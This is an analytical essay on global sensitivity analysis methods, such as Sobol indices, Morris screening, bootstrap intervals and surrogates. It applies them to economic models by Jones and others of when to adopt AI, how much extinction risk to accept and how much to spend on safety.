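For example, using the eight runs, a row of A could be γ = 1, g = 10% and δ = 0.5%, which gives yA = 140 years, and the matching row of B could be γ = 2, g = 5% and δ = 1%, which gives yB = 0. The hybrid rows give 11 years with γ swapped, 80 with g swapped and 40 with δ swapped. This row adds about 8,320 to Jansen's sum of halved squares for γ, 1,800 for g and 5,000 for δ. It adds nothing to Saltelli's sum for any input's first-order index, because yB is zero.

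The differences yA − yi are elementary effects before division by the step. Jansen's total index averages their squares, whereas μ* averages their absolute values, so the two measures are closely related. They rank the inputs in the same order for the eight runs. Squaring gives more weight to occasional large effects, and dividing by the output variance makes Jansen's index a share of that variance, which μ* is not.

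A third method, by Martinez, takes the correlation between yB and yi as the first-order index, and 1 minus the correlation between yA and yi as the total index. In *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025) prefer it for their models of chemical reactions in cells because they consider it numerically stable and the most efficient.

### How many rows are enough?

Jones samples five inputs in his spending model, so each row requires seven runs. A sample of 1,000 rows would take 7,000 runs and yield the first-order and total indices for all five inputs. The 10 million solutions he has already computed would have been enough for about 1.4 million rows if he had arranged the draws in this pattern.

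Willingness to pay is a convenient test of how accurate the estimates are with a given number of rows, because the product formula gives its exact indices. The extinction risk δ0 has a first-order index of 0.36 and a total index of 0.52. With 1,000 rows, and treating the output variance as known, the standard error of the first-order index is 0.047 by Saltelli's formula. Subtracting the mean output from every run beforehand reduces it to 0.034. The total index has a standard error of 0.035 by Jansen's formula. Reducing the first-order error further, to 0.01, would take about 11,000 rows, or 56,000 runs for the three inputs. These figures, too, are new calculations. An analyst could run the same code on this product first, and use it for optimal spending only after it reproduces the known indices.

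Newman and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 runs per input for Morris screening, which would be 50 to 500 runs for Jones's five inputs. Their rule for Sobol indices gives a range of 5,500(k + 2) to 1,000(k + 2) runs, where k is the number of inputs. This range contains a misprint, because its lower limit is above its upper one. If the lower limit should be 500(k + 2), five inputs would need 3,500 to 7,000 runs.

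A rule of thumb cannot guarantee convergence for a particular model, so the analyst should also estimate the sampling error. The bootstrap does this without new model runs. The analyst draws N rows at random from the existing N, with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. Each row of A must stay with the matching rows of B and the hybrids. The analyst then recalculates the indices, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For Morris screening, the analyst resamples whole trajectories instead of rows.

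The best way to tell whether one input ranks above another is to calculate the difference between their indices in every bootstrap sample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. The indices' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because both indices come from the same rows and share some of their error.

Bootstrap intervals account only for sampling error. If a solver stops at the wrong optimum, as Houlden's did, the index may be wrong even if its interval is narrow. In Jones's spending model, the indices of δ0 and φ must be equal, so the interval for their difference provides one extra check.

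Adding runs can narrow intervals that are too wide, but Newman and colleagues warn that this is difficult with Morris or Sobol designs because the sampling algorithm depends on the planned number of runs. Their warning applies to designs that spread the whole sample evenly over the input space, but independent random trajectories or rows can be added at any time. The mogp-emulator *Procedure* documentation also describes a sequential version of Morris screening meant to minimise the number of runs, and another version that places the points so that all of them remain useful for later analysis.

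### First-order indices from runs that already exist

Jones drew his 10 million sets of inputs independently, without hybrids, so the estimators above do not apply to them. Given-data methods can still estimate the first-order indices. The analyst sorts the existing runs by one input, say δ0, and divides them into bins. Within a narrow bin, δ0 hardly varies, so the output variance there comes almost entirely from the other inputs. Averaging that variance over the bins gives the part of the total variance that would remain after learning δ0.

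Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, write the estimator as

Si ≈ 1 − Σ (nm/N) · s²m / s²,

where nm is the number of runs in bin m, s²m is the variance of the output in that bin, and s² is the variance over all N runs. To get the index of another input, the analyst only has to sort the same runs again, so the number of runs does not depend on the number of inputs.

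Wide bins bias the index downwards because the input still varies inside them. In the earlier log utility example, g is fixed at 10% and the hazard δ is uniform between 0.5% and 1.5%. The hazard is the only uncertain input, so its true index is 1. Even with unlimited runs, two equal bins would give 0.65, five would give 0.94 and ten would give 0.98. More bins reduce this bias but leave fewer runs in each, which makes the variance estimates less precise. Jones's 10 million draws would allow 100 bins with 100,000 draws in each.

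Portone and colleagues find that the usual practice of giving every bin the same number of runs can cause considerable bias, even in large samples. They suggest using bins of equal width instead. The choice makes no difference for Jones's inputs because they are uniformly distributed, so bins of equal width also have equal probability.

Total indices are much harder to obtain this way. The analyst would need groups of runs that nearly agree on every input except one. With five inputs, dividing each of the other four into ten bins gives 10,000 groups. Jones's draws would put about 1,000 runs in each group, which might be enough, but a more typical sample of 10,000 runs would average only one per group, too few to calculate a variance. Portone and colleagues restrict their method to first-order indices because total indices need far more samples. For Jones's model, running the hybrids would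 be simpler.

### When a surrogate is worth fitting

Some models are too slow for any of these methods. Friedl and colleagues cite 100,000 processor hours for each solution of a stochastic climate-economy model. At that rate, 7,000 runs for five inputs would take 700 million hours, or about 80,000 years on one processor.

Analysts can fit a surrogate, or emulator, to a limited number of runs of the full model, then use this fast approximation in place of the model to calculate the indices. Friedl and colleagues recommend neural networks when training data are plentiful and the relationships are complicated, and Gaussian processes when data are scarce. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the output for any combination of inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

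*Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to calculate the indices from a Gaussian process surrogate. The simpler way uses the surrogate's average prediction in place of the model and gives a single value for each index. This is reliable only if the prediction is accurate over the whole range of inputs, and the result doesn't show whether it is. The other way draws many complete functions consistent with the training runs, calculates the indices for each, and reports how much they vary. If the indices vary widely, the surrogate needs more training runs. A bootstrap of the surrogate's output would miss this source of error, because it measures only sampling error, which the analyst can shrink by generating more rows from the surrogate.

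Jones's spending model doesn't need a surrogate, but one would have trouble with it because the best level of spending is often exactly zero and rises from there with a kink. Gaussian processes usually assume smooth functions, so they would round off the kink and predict small positive or negative spending where the true answer is zero. It would be safer to fit a surrogate to a quantity without a kink, such as α · w, and use it to decide where spending is zero.

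A surrogate saves time only if it needs fewer runs than a direct calculation. Newman and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to 500 runs, which took about 15 minutes, because their software froze with larger samples. This is worthwhile if each model run takes an hour, but not if it takes a thousandth of a second. The analyst also needs additional runs, left out of the fitting, to test the surrogate's predictions.

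### Seven methods on three simulators

Newman and colleagues applied seven methods of global sensitivity analysis to three environmental simulators. The river flow simulator has 6 inputs, and the analysis included 13 inputs from the water quality simulator and 12 from the barley crop simulator. The methods included Morris screening, Sobol indices, linear regression, regression trees, random forests and Gaussian processes.

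Kendall's W measures how closely the methods agreed on the ranking of inputs, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.80 for river flow, 0.89 for dissolved phosphorus in the water and 0.83 for the barley harvest. In the river-flow model, all the methods ranked the same two inputs highest, including linear regression, even though it explained only about 30% of the variance in the output.

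The methods gave less similar estimates of how much each input matters. To compare them, Newman and colleagues combined the two Morris measures into the square root of μ*² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation, and scaled each method's results to add to 1. For the barley harvest, the leading input scored 0.28 with Morris and 0.63 with the total Sobol index. For phosphorus, the figures were 0.27 and 0.54. Most of the gap arises because the Morris measure is in the units of the output, while variance is in squared units. Squaring the published Morris values and rescaling them raises the Morris figures to 0.53 for barley and 0.45 for phosphorus.

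This difference matters when an analyst uses a cut-off to decide which inputs to fix. With a cut-off of 0.02 on the scaled values for the barley model, the analyst could fix seven of the twelve inputs using total Sobol indices, but only two using the Morris measure. This is the safer error for screening, because keeping an unimportant input adds some model runs, while fixing an important one spoils the result.

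Newman and colleagues based their comparison on 10,000 combinations of inputs for every method except Gaussian processes, so they did not test how well Morris screening works with only 60 or 100 runs, the small number that makes it attractive. The rankings at 3,000 and 10,000 combinations were quite similar for river flow but differed for some outputs of the two larger simulators. They found Sobol indices the easiest to interpret.

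### Choosing a method

Screening is unnecessary for a model that has a closed-form solution or requires solving only one equation, and both of Jones's models are of this kind. An analyst could add the three inputs that he holds fixed in his spending simulation (curvature, the discount factor and the weight on future generations) and calculate indices for all eight inputs. That would take ten runs per row, or 100,000 runs for 10,000 rows, which is a hundredth of the number he has already done.

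Screening becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of inputs or the solver is slow. For the 51 inputs that Anderson and colleagues varied in the climate model DICE, Sobol indices with 1,000 rows would take 53,000 runs, or 37 days at one minute per run. Ten Morris trajectories would take 520 runs, or less than nine hours. If screening left ten inputs, their Sobol indices would take another 12,000 runs, or a little over eight days. Newman and colleagues similarly narrowed the more than 50 inputs of their barley model after a first round of analysis showed that many had little or no effect.

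With hundreds of inputs, even Morris screening may require too many model runs. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) reviews designs that need fewer runs, including group screening, in which the analyst changes several inputs at once and tests them separately only if the group has an effect. It also discusses the risk that opposite effects within a group cancel. Averaging absolute values does not prevent this, because the effects cancel before the analyst sees the output. Analysts therefore try to group inputs that push the output in the same direction, which requires knowing those directions in advance.

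Morris screening is enough if the analyst only needs to find inputs that can be held fixed. To measure the share of the variance that each remaining input explains, the analyst has to calculate Sobol indices, after first fitting a surrogate if thousands of model runs would take too long.

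## Which inputs matter most, and for which output?

The ranking of inputs depends on the output, even when the model and the input ranges stay the same. This shows in the eight runs of Jones's simple model, which combine two values each of curvature (γ), growth boost (g) and hazard (δ).

### How long to run the AI, how much risk to accept, and whether to start

If the eight runs are equally likely, the best period of AI use averages 35.6 years, with a variance of 2,213. It averages 65 years under log utility (γ = 1) and 6.1 years at γ = 2. Both are 29.43 years from the overall average, so γ alone contributes a variance of 29.43² = 866, or 39% of the total. The other shares below are calculated the same way. The first column covers the best period of AI use, the second the total extinction risk that society accepts, and the third the decision whether to use the AI at all. All these figures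 are new calculations from Jones's formulas.

| Source of variance | Years of use | Accepted risk | Use it at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ alone | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0 |
| δ alone | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| g alone | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| γ and δ | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0 |
| γ and g | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |
| g and δ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total index of γ | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Total index of δ | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
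| Total index of g | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The optimal number of years to use AI depends most on the curvature of utility (γ), then on the hazard (δ), and much less on the growth boost. γ and δ interact strongly because doubling the hazard shortens the optimal period of use by 90 years on average under log utility (γ = 1) but by only 8 years at γ = 2. The growth boost and the hazard hardly interact, and under log utility they do so only because the optimal number of years cannot fall below zero.

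The growth boost (g) matters more for accepted risk than for the schedule. For accepted risk, its sensitivity index equals that of the hazard (δ), because accepted risk depends only on the ratio of the two and both inputs double between their low and high values here. Halving the hazard changes accepted risk less than it changes the schedule, because society uses a safer AI for longer.

The curvature γ does not affect the yes-or-no decision, because society should start whenever g/δ exceeds 6, today's value of a year of life. The ratio is 20 in one of the four combinations of growth and hazard, 10 in two and 5 in one, so the answer is no only when growth is slow and the hazard is high. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the output has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 3/16. The mean is 1 when the hazard is low and 0.5 when it is high. These two conditional means have a variance of 1/16, so the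 hazard alone accounts for a third of the total variance. By the same reasoning, growth alone accounts for another third, and the interaction between the two accounts for the rest.

Other distributions for g and δ would change these thirds, but the index of γ would stay at exactly zero as long as γ is independent of the other inputs. Two economists who disagree about curvature can therefore agree on whether to switch the AI on but differ by decades on when to switch it off.

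### If today's value of life is also uncertain

Curvature has no effect on the decision to start because Jones sets today's value of a year of life at 6 for every γ. Suppose this value is also uncertain and could be 3 or 9, the same proportional range (half to one and a half times the baseline) that Jones later uses for the value of remaining life. Society should use the AI in all four combinations of growth and hazard if the value is 3, but should refuse in one of them, as before, if it is 9. It should therefore refuse in one case out of eight, and the variance of the decision splits into seven equal parts: one for each of g, δ and the value of life, one for each pairwise interaction, and one for the three-way interaction. Each of these three inputs has a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 4/7, while curvature still has an index of zero.

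The index for curvature, γ, rises above zero once γ is allowed to change today's value of life. In the utility function that Growiec and Prettner use, a year of life today is worth about 10.8 times yearly consumption at γ = 1 and about 47,000 times at γ = 2. Under Jones's rule, these values allow AI use in only one of the original eight runs, the one with log utility, fast growth and a low hazard. Curvature then has a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 4/7, the same as growth and hazard. The range of γ and the rule are unchanged, so the whole increase comes from letting γ change the value of life, a calibration choice that an analyst might not think of as an input.

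Uncertainty about the value of life also affects the number of years of use, and it matters more than uncertainty about the growth boost. Over the sixteen combinations of all four inputs, the total indices are 0.61 for γ, 0.35 for δ, 0.27 for the value of life and 0.11 for the growth boost g. Under log utility, raising the value of life from 3 to 9 shortens the optimal period of use by 60 years when the growth boost is 10%, and by up to 120 years when it is 5%, because a slower-growing economy takes longer to make up the same loss.

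### What the discount rate does in the simple model

The discount rate ρ has an index of zero for all three outputs in the table because it multiplies welfare by the same factor at every T. But it can account for most of the variance in welfare itself. Suppose ρ is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, independently of the eight combinations of the other inputs. The factor 1/ρ is then 100 or 33.3, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.25. Expected utility at the best T ranges only from 6 to 9.9 across the eight runs, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.034. Welfare is the product of 1/ρ and expected utility, so the discount rate has a first-order index of 0.85 and a total index of 0.88. The other inputs together explain 12% of the variance, excluding their interactions with ρ.

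The ratio of welfare with AI to welfare without it is more closely tied to the decision than welfare alone, and the discount rate cancels from that ratio. An analyst who chose welfare as the output might conclude that society should settle the ethics of discounting before anything else, even though no discount rate would change what society should do.

### Longer lives and the cut-off risk

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and lets AI lengthen lives, so the discount rate no longer cancels out. Society makes one permanent decision about whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity, and mortality either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction,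 and the model's output is the cut-off risk, the largest such risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive. Births add to the population at a rate b and deaths reduce it at a rate m, so welfare t years ahead has a weight of exp(−rt), where r = ρ − b + m is the effective discount rate. With today's population and consumption set to 1, and γ above 1, welfare is

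U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)],

where ū, the upper bound of utility, equals 6 + 1/(γ − 1). The cut-off risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, so r is 2% without AI. At γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. Growth of 10% raises it to 341.7, and the cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If mortality also halves, r falls to 1.5%, welfare rises to 458, and the cut-off is 29%. His full results are:

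| Curvature | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With equal weight on all twelve cells, curvature (γ) alone explains 68% of the variance in the cut-off, mortality 10% and growth 7%. The interaction between curvature and growth explains another 13%. However, most economists who use such models regard γ above 1 as realistic. In the bottom two rows, where γ is above 1, mortality explains 98% of the variance, curvature 2%, and the choice between 10% growth and infinite consumption about 0.2%.

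Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both concern how many people are alive, whereas extra consumption affects welfare through a utility function that flattens out. As γ rises, the consumption terms shrink and the cut-off approaches 1 minus the ratio of the two effective discount rates. With r at 1.5% and 2%, this limit is 25%, close to the 26.5% and 26.9% in the bottom row.

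The same ratio explains why the effect of discounting changes direction. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which gives the future more weight, and recalculates the cut-offs for a singularity. At γ = 2, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality is unchanged, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves mortality. A one-at-a-time analysis would show only one of these effects, depending on its assumption about mortality. Over these four cases, mortality explains 63% of the variance in the cut-off, the discount rate 16% and their interaction 21%.

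Patience lowers the cut-off when mortality is unchanged because a society without AI is also getting richer. The cut-off for a singularity is then

1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1) · 2%/r].

At γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7, the same limit as in the simple model, where consumption never grows without AI. The second factor is 1/2 at r = 2%, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of the same discounted utility gain. The second factor approaches zero as r falls towards zero, because a more patient society can wait for ordinary growth and has a longer future to lose.

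Jones's 91% cut-off warrants more caution. It is correct for the value of ρ − b he chose, −0.45%, but the cut-off is most sensitive to the discount rate near that value. The effective discount rate there is 0.55% without AI and only 0.05% with it, just above the point where welfare with AI becomes infinite. If ρ − b is zero, the same formula gives a cut-off of 52%.

With γ = 1.01 and unchanged mortality, the formula shows that less discounting slightly lowers the cut-off for a singularity, from 93% to 91%, but raises the cut-off for 10% growth from 35% to 56%. This contradicts Jones's remark that the results for 10% growth are very similar to those for a singularity. The cut-off for 10% growth rises because, near log utility, decades of fast growth keep adding to welfare, and less discounting gives the later decades more weight.

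Because births continue at the same rate, lower mortality also makes the population grow permanently faster, and much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise not have existed. Jones acknowledges this concern and responds with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan. The population no longer grows permanently, but it still doubles, so a utilitarian who does not discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction. Houlden's post on *The AI Dilemma* attributes the high cut-offs to total utilitarianism, under which welfare rises in proportion to the number of people.

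The direction of the change in mortality is also an assumption. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI might reduce the background risk of extinction from other causes, for example through vaccines, or increase it by making deadly pathogens easier to design. Background risk enters Jones's formula the same way as mortality. If AI raised their sum by half a percentage point a year instead of lowering it, welfare at γ = 2 and 10% growth would be 272, below the 325 without AI. Society should then refuse AI even if adopting it carried no immediate risk.

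### Whether to spend on safety, and how much

In Jones's 2025 model, the effectiveness of safety spending depends on the removable share φ of the extinction risk δ0 and the fraction ξ that one year's GDP would remove. The share φ enters only through its product with δ0, so under Jones's distributions φ and δ0 have equal sensitivity indices for every output. The fraction ξ affects α, the rate at which spending lowers the risk, but not willingness to pay, w.

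Society should spend money if α · w, the return on the first dollar, exceeds 1, and nothing otherwise. Because α · w is a product of separate factors, the formula for products also gives its exact indices. The factor containing ξ, −ln(1 − ξ), has a squared coefficient of variation of 0.86 on Jones's distribution, more than twice that of δ0 or φ. In the first-order indices below, the period is fixed at ten years, and in the last row the value of life is also fixed at its baseline.

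| Output | δ0 | φ | ξ | Value of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, w | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Return on the first dollar, α · w | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Whether to spend anything | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 | fixed |

The last row comes from numerically integrating the condition for zero spending. Learning ξ would help more than learning δ0 or φ in deciding whether society should have a safety programme, although ξ does not affect how much safety is worth. About a third of the variance in that row comes from interactions, because one favourable input does not help if another is close to zero.

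The best share of GDP to spend is not a product, so no such formula exists for it, and an exact ranking of the inputs requires a simulation. The share rises with ξ at first and then falls, so ξ could have a small first-order index and still strongly affect the share in most individual cases. Across the grid of nine combinations of δ0 and ξ solved earlier, weighted equally, δ0 explains 75% of the variance in spending, ξ 12% and their interaction 14%. This is only a hint, because the grid keeps ξ between 0.2 and 0.8, while Jones's distribution runs from 0 to 0.99 and includes both useless programmes and extremely effective ones.

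The weight on future generations is probably one of the most important inputs. Jones otherwise keeps it at zero. When he gives weight to a future population as large as the present one, mean spending in his simulation more than doubles, from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the proportion of draws with zero spending falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

### Growiec and Prettner's outputs

Growiec and Prettner solve their model for the largest immediate extinction risk that a planner would tolerate, and for the earliest date at which the planner would accept certain extinction. Both calculations use the same values of curvature, growth under AI and the discount rate. In the second, the planner weighs a fixed number of years of rapid growth, after which AI is certain to end humanity, against an endless future without AI. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and γ = 1.5, the planner accepts AI only if extinction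 is at least 196 years away.

Giving equal weight to the 60 combinations with γ at 1, 1.5 or 2 yields the following first-order indices, with total indices in brackets. (At γ = 0.7, welfare is sometimes infinite.)

| Input | Tolerated immediate risk | Earliest tolerable extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, γ | 0.68 (0.89) | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Discount rate, ρ | 0.06 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.83) |
| Growth under AI | 0.04 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.00) |

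Curvature (γ) matters most for the probability of doom, while the discount rate matters most for the earliest tolerable date of doom. With 30% growth and γ = 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% moves that date from 118 to 3,567 years. Raising growth from 5% to 40% at a 3% discount rate moves it only from 228 to 194 years. The sensitivity indices for γ include its effect on the value of life, because this model does not hold that value constant.

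The discount rate has a small index for immediate risk partly because its effect changes direction. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, since it gives more weight to the high consumption that follows. This holds in their table under log utility, where lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk from 34% to 88% with 30% growth. At γ = 2, the same change makes the tolerated risk about six times smaller. Utility is then bounded, so the extra consumption soon adds almost nothing, while extinction would still eliminate the entire future. Patience also raises Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth near log utility and lowers them at γ = 2.

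For willingness to pay, only growth and the discount rate are varied, and the discount rate matters more. With every combination of the two weighted equally, the discount rate explains 94% of the variance in what people would pay to avoid certain extinction after 100 years, 83% for a pair of 1% risks (one immediate, one after 50 years) and 68% for a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Growth explains 3%, 12% and 25% in the same three cases. The discount rate matters least when the risk is immediate, but it still matters there because it affects how much the lost future is worth.

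In Jones's spending model, by contrast, the discount rate has little effect. Jones takes the value of remaining life from figures policymakers already use and discounts it over a ten-year wait, whereas Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of an endless future from the discount rate. Both call their result willingness to pay, but a sensitivity index from one model is of little use for understanding the other.

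### When growth makes the world safer

In all these models, growth is what society gains by taking a risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has dangerous technology, so standing still is not safe. Technology A grows at a rate g and determines how much people could consume. A planner decides what fraction x of this they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly hazard is

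δ = h · A^a · x^b,

where h sets the overall level of danger, a measures how much technology adds to it, and b measures how strongly sacrifices of consumption reduce it. When people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption is worth less and survival is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share for safety and the hazard falls.

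If the output is whether humanity has any chance of surviving forever, only a few inputs matter. The chance is positive if b exceeds a and γ exceeds 1. The first condition means that better technology allows a lower hazard without lower consumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it throughout. Given steady growth, neither the discount rate nor the size of g can turn a positive chance into zero. Curvature can, because the hazard eventually falls at a yearly rate of

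g · (b − a)(γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1).

At γ = 1 this rate is zero, and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly to keep the total risk finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Long-run survival therefore requires high curvature here, although high curvature is a reason to refuse AI in Jones's models.

The probability of survival depends on all the inputs, unlike whether survival is possible at all. In their simulation, γ is 1.5, growth and the discount rate are both 2%, a is 1 and b is 2. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which leaves a 65% chance of survival. The hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, but would fall by 1% a year if γ were 3.

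The effectiveness of safety efforts, b, is especially uncertain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose b = 2 partly to make their illustration clear. In an appendix, they derive a value of at least 87 from another paper's estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending would lower the risk over the next decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. With b at 87, the hazard would eventually fall by almost 1% a year instead of 0.4%. They caution that this estimate is based on a small sacrifice, and b may not stay constant for large ones.

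They also compare growth with discounting. Once the planner is making large sacrifices, a permanent 10% rise in the level of technology lowers the hazard by 1.9% in their simulation, while dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by 7.3%. These percentages are new calculations from their formulas. The two effects are equal at γ = 3, and technology has the larger effect above that. So whether growth or discounting matters more depends on curvature in this model too.

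Whether faster growth raises or lowers extinction risk depends on an input that Jones's models leave out. Jumping ten years ahead along the same technology path would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of danger. But the danger may come from developing technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If x stays fixed, faster development lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, raises it when ζ is above 1, and has no effect when ζ equals 1. They note that Jones's AI model implicitly sets ζ to 1. A sensitivity analysis of his model can't measure how much this choice matters, because ζ isn't one of its inputs.

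In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if the planner adjusts x in response to the danger and is already making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk for any ζ below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 in their simulation. This result depends on the quality of policy. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of the pace of technology, and an acceleration turns a finite total risk into an infinite one, so the chance of survival falls to zero. A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds more generally that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, and that below this rate society does not have to trade consumption against survival.

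## How far do the rankings depend on the assumed ranges and distributions?

A sensitivity index depends on both the model and the distributions chosen for its inputs, so someone who accepts Jones's equations but doubts his ranges has no reason to accept indices calculated from those ranges. Newman and colleagues call the choice of parameter ranges "particularly critical" for every method they compared. All the calculations below are new and use the published formulas.

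### Five times the risk, the same shares

When Jones raises the upper limit on the extinction risk δ0 from 2% to 10%, mean optimal spending rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, but each input's share of the variance in willingness to pay stays the same. These shares depend only on each input's squared coefficient of variation, which is 1/3 for any uniform distribution that starts at zero. The variance of willingness to pay becomes 25 times as large, and δ0 still explains 36% of it.

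The lower limit has more influence. If δ0 runs from 0.5% to 1.5%, its mean is still 1%, but the ratio falls to 1/12 and the first-order index to 0.15.

The shape of the distribution matters too. A log-uniform distribution treats equal ratios as equally likely, so if it runs from 0.1% to 10%, half of the probability lies below 1% and half above. Its moments, for a range from a to b, are

mean = (b − a)/ln(b/a), and mean square = (b² − a²)/(2 · ln(b/a)).

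With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, ln(b/a) is 4.605, the mean is 0.0215 and the mean square is 0.001086. Dividing the mean square by the squared mean gives 2.349, and subtracting 1 leaves a squared coefficient of variation of 1.349. The removable share φ and the value of life L keep their ratios of 1/3 and 1/12, so the product formula gives

S = 1.349/(2.349 × 4/3 × 13/12 − 1) = 0.56, and T = 0.56 × 4/3 × 13/12 = 0.81.

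| Distribution of δ0 | Mean of δ0 | First-order index of δ0 | Total index of δ0 | First-order index of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.5% to 1.5% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Uniform, 0% to 2% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Uniform, 0% to 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Log-uniform, 0.1% to 10% | 2.15% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

Under the log-uniform distribution, δ0 exceeds 5% in 15% of draws, but those draws account for 75% of its mean square. Most of the variance in willingness to pay therefore comes from a minority of high-risk draws. Someone using the table to choose what to study would pick how far spending can reduce the risk if they read the first row, but the size of the risk if they read the last, even though both distributions are centred on 1% (the first by its mean, the last by its median).

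An output with a threshold behaves differently from a product. For the decision whether to spend anything on safety, with the value of life and the period held at their baselines, raising the ceiling on δ0 from 2% to 10% lowers the first-order indices of δ0 and φ from 0.19 to 0.17 each, and that of the effectiveness ξ from 0.30 to 0.26. The ranking stays the same, but interactions grow from about a third of the variance to 40%. At the higher ceiling, zero spending is rarer and more often requires two or three unfavourable inputs together.

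### When there is no variance to divide

In Jones's model of AI use, a range that looks harmless can make the variance infinite. Under log utility the best number of years is 1/δ − 6/g, which grows without limit as the hazard δ approaches zero. Suppose the growth boost g is 10% and the hazard is uniform up to 1.5% a year. The lower limit then determines the results:

| Lowest hazard | Mean years of use | Standard deviation |
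|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 133 | 171 |
| 0.01% | 276 | 744 |
| 0% | infinite | undefined |

If the hazard's range starts at zero, the Sobol indices don't exist, because the output variance in their denominator is not finite. A program will still compute estimates from a finite sample. With 10,000 draws, the smallest hazard would typically be around 0.00015%, for which the best run is several hundred thousand years. That one draw would dominate the sample variance and therefore the estimated indices. Taking more draws makes the problem worse, because the smallest hazard then tends to be even closer to zero.

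The problem arises only when utility is logarithmic (γ = 1) or close to it. At γ = 2 the best run grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so its variance is finite even if the hazard can be zero. Drawing γ uniformly between 1 and 2 gives a finite mean but still an infinite variance, because values of γ near 1 behave too much like log utility.

An analyst could impose a positive lower limit, but the table shows how much the results would then depend on it, and nobody knows whether the smallest plausible hazard is 0.1% or 0.01%. Analysing the total extinction risk that society accepts, 1 − exp(−δT*), is safer. Under log utility this risk never exceeds 63%, however small the hazard. If the hazard runs from zero to one sixtieth, the highest value at which society would use the AI when g is 10%, and the curvature γ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, then curvature explains 62% of the variance in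 accepted risk, the hazard 21% and their interaction 17%. These shares are well defined, but they apply to accepted risk, not to years of use.

Another option for outputs with heavy tails is to use moment-independent measures, which Kozlova and Yeomans recommend. These measure how far the output's whole distribution shifts when an input becomes known, so they don't require finite variance. But the result is a statistical distance, which is harder to interpret than a share of variance.

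### Evidence on extinction risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that respondents gave a median probability of 10% that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

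Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. It also describes a chart of 2022 estimates that range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This partly supports a log-uniform distribution, although over a wider range than the one used above.

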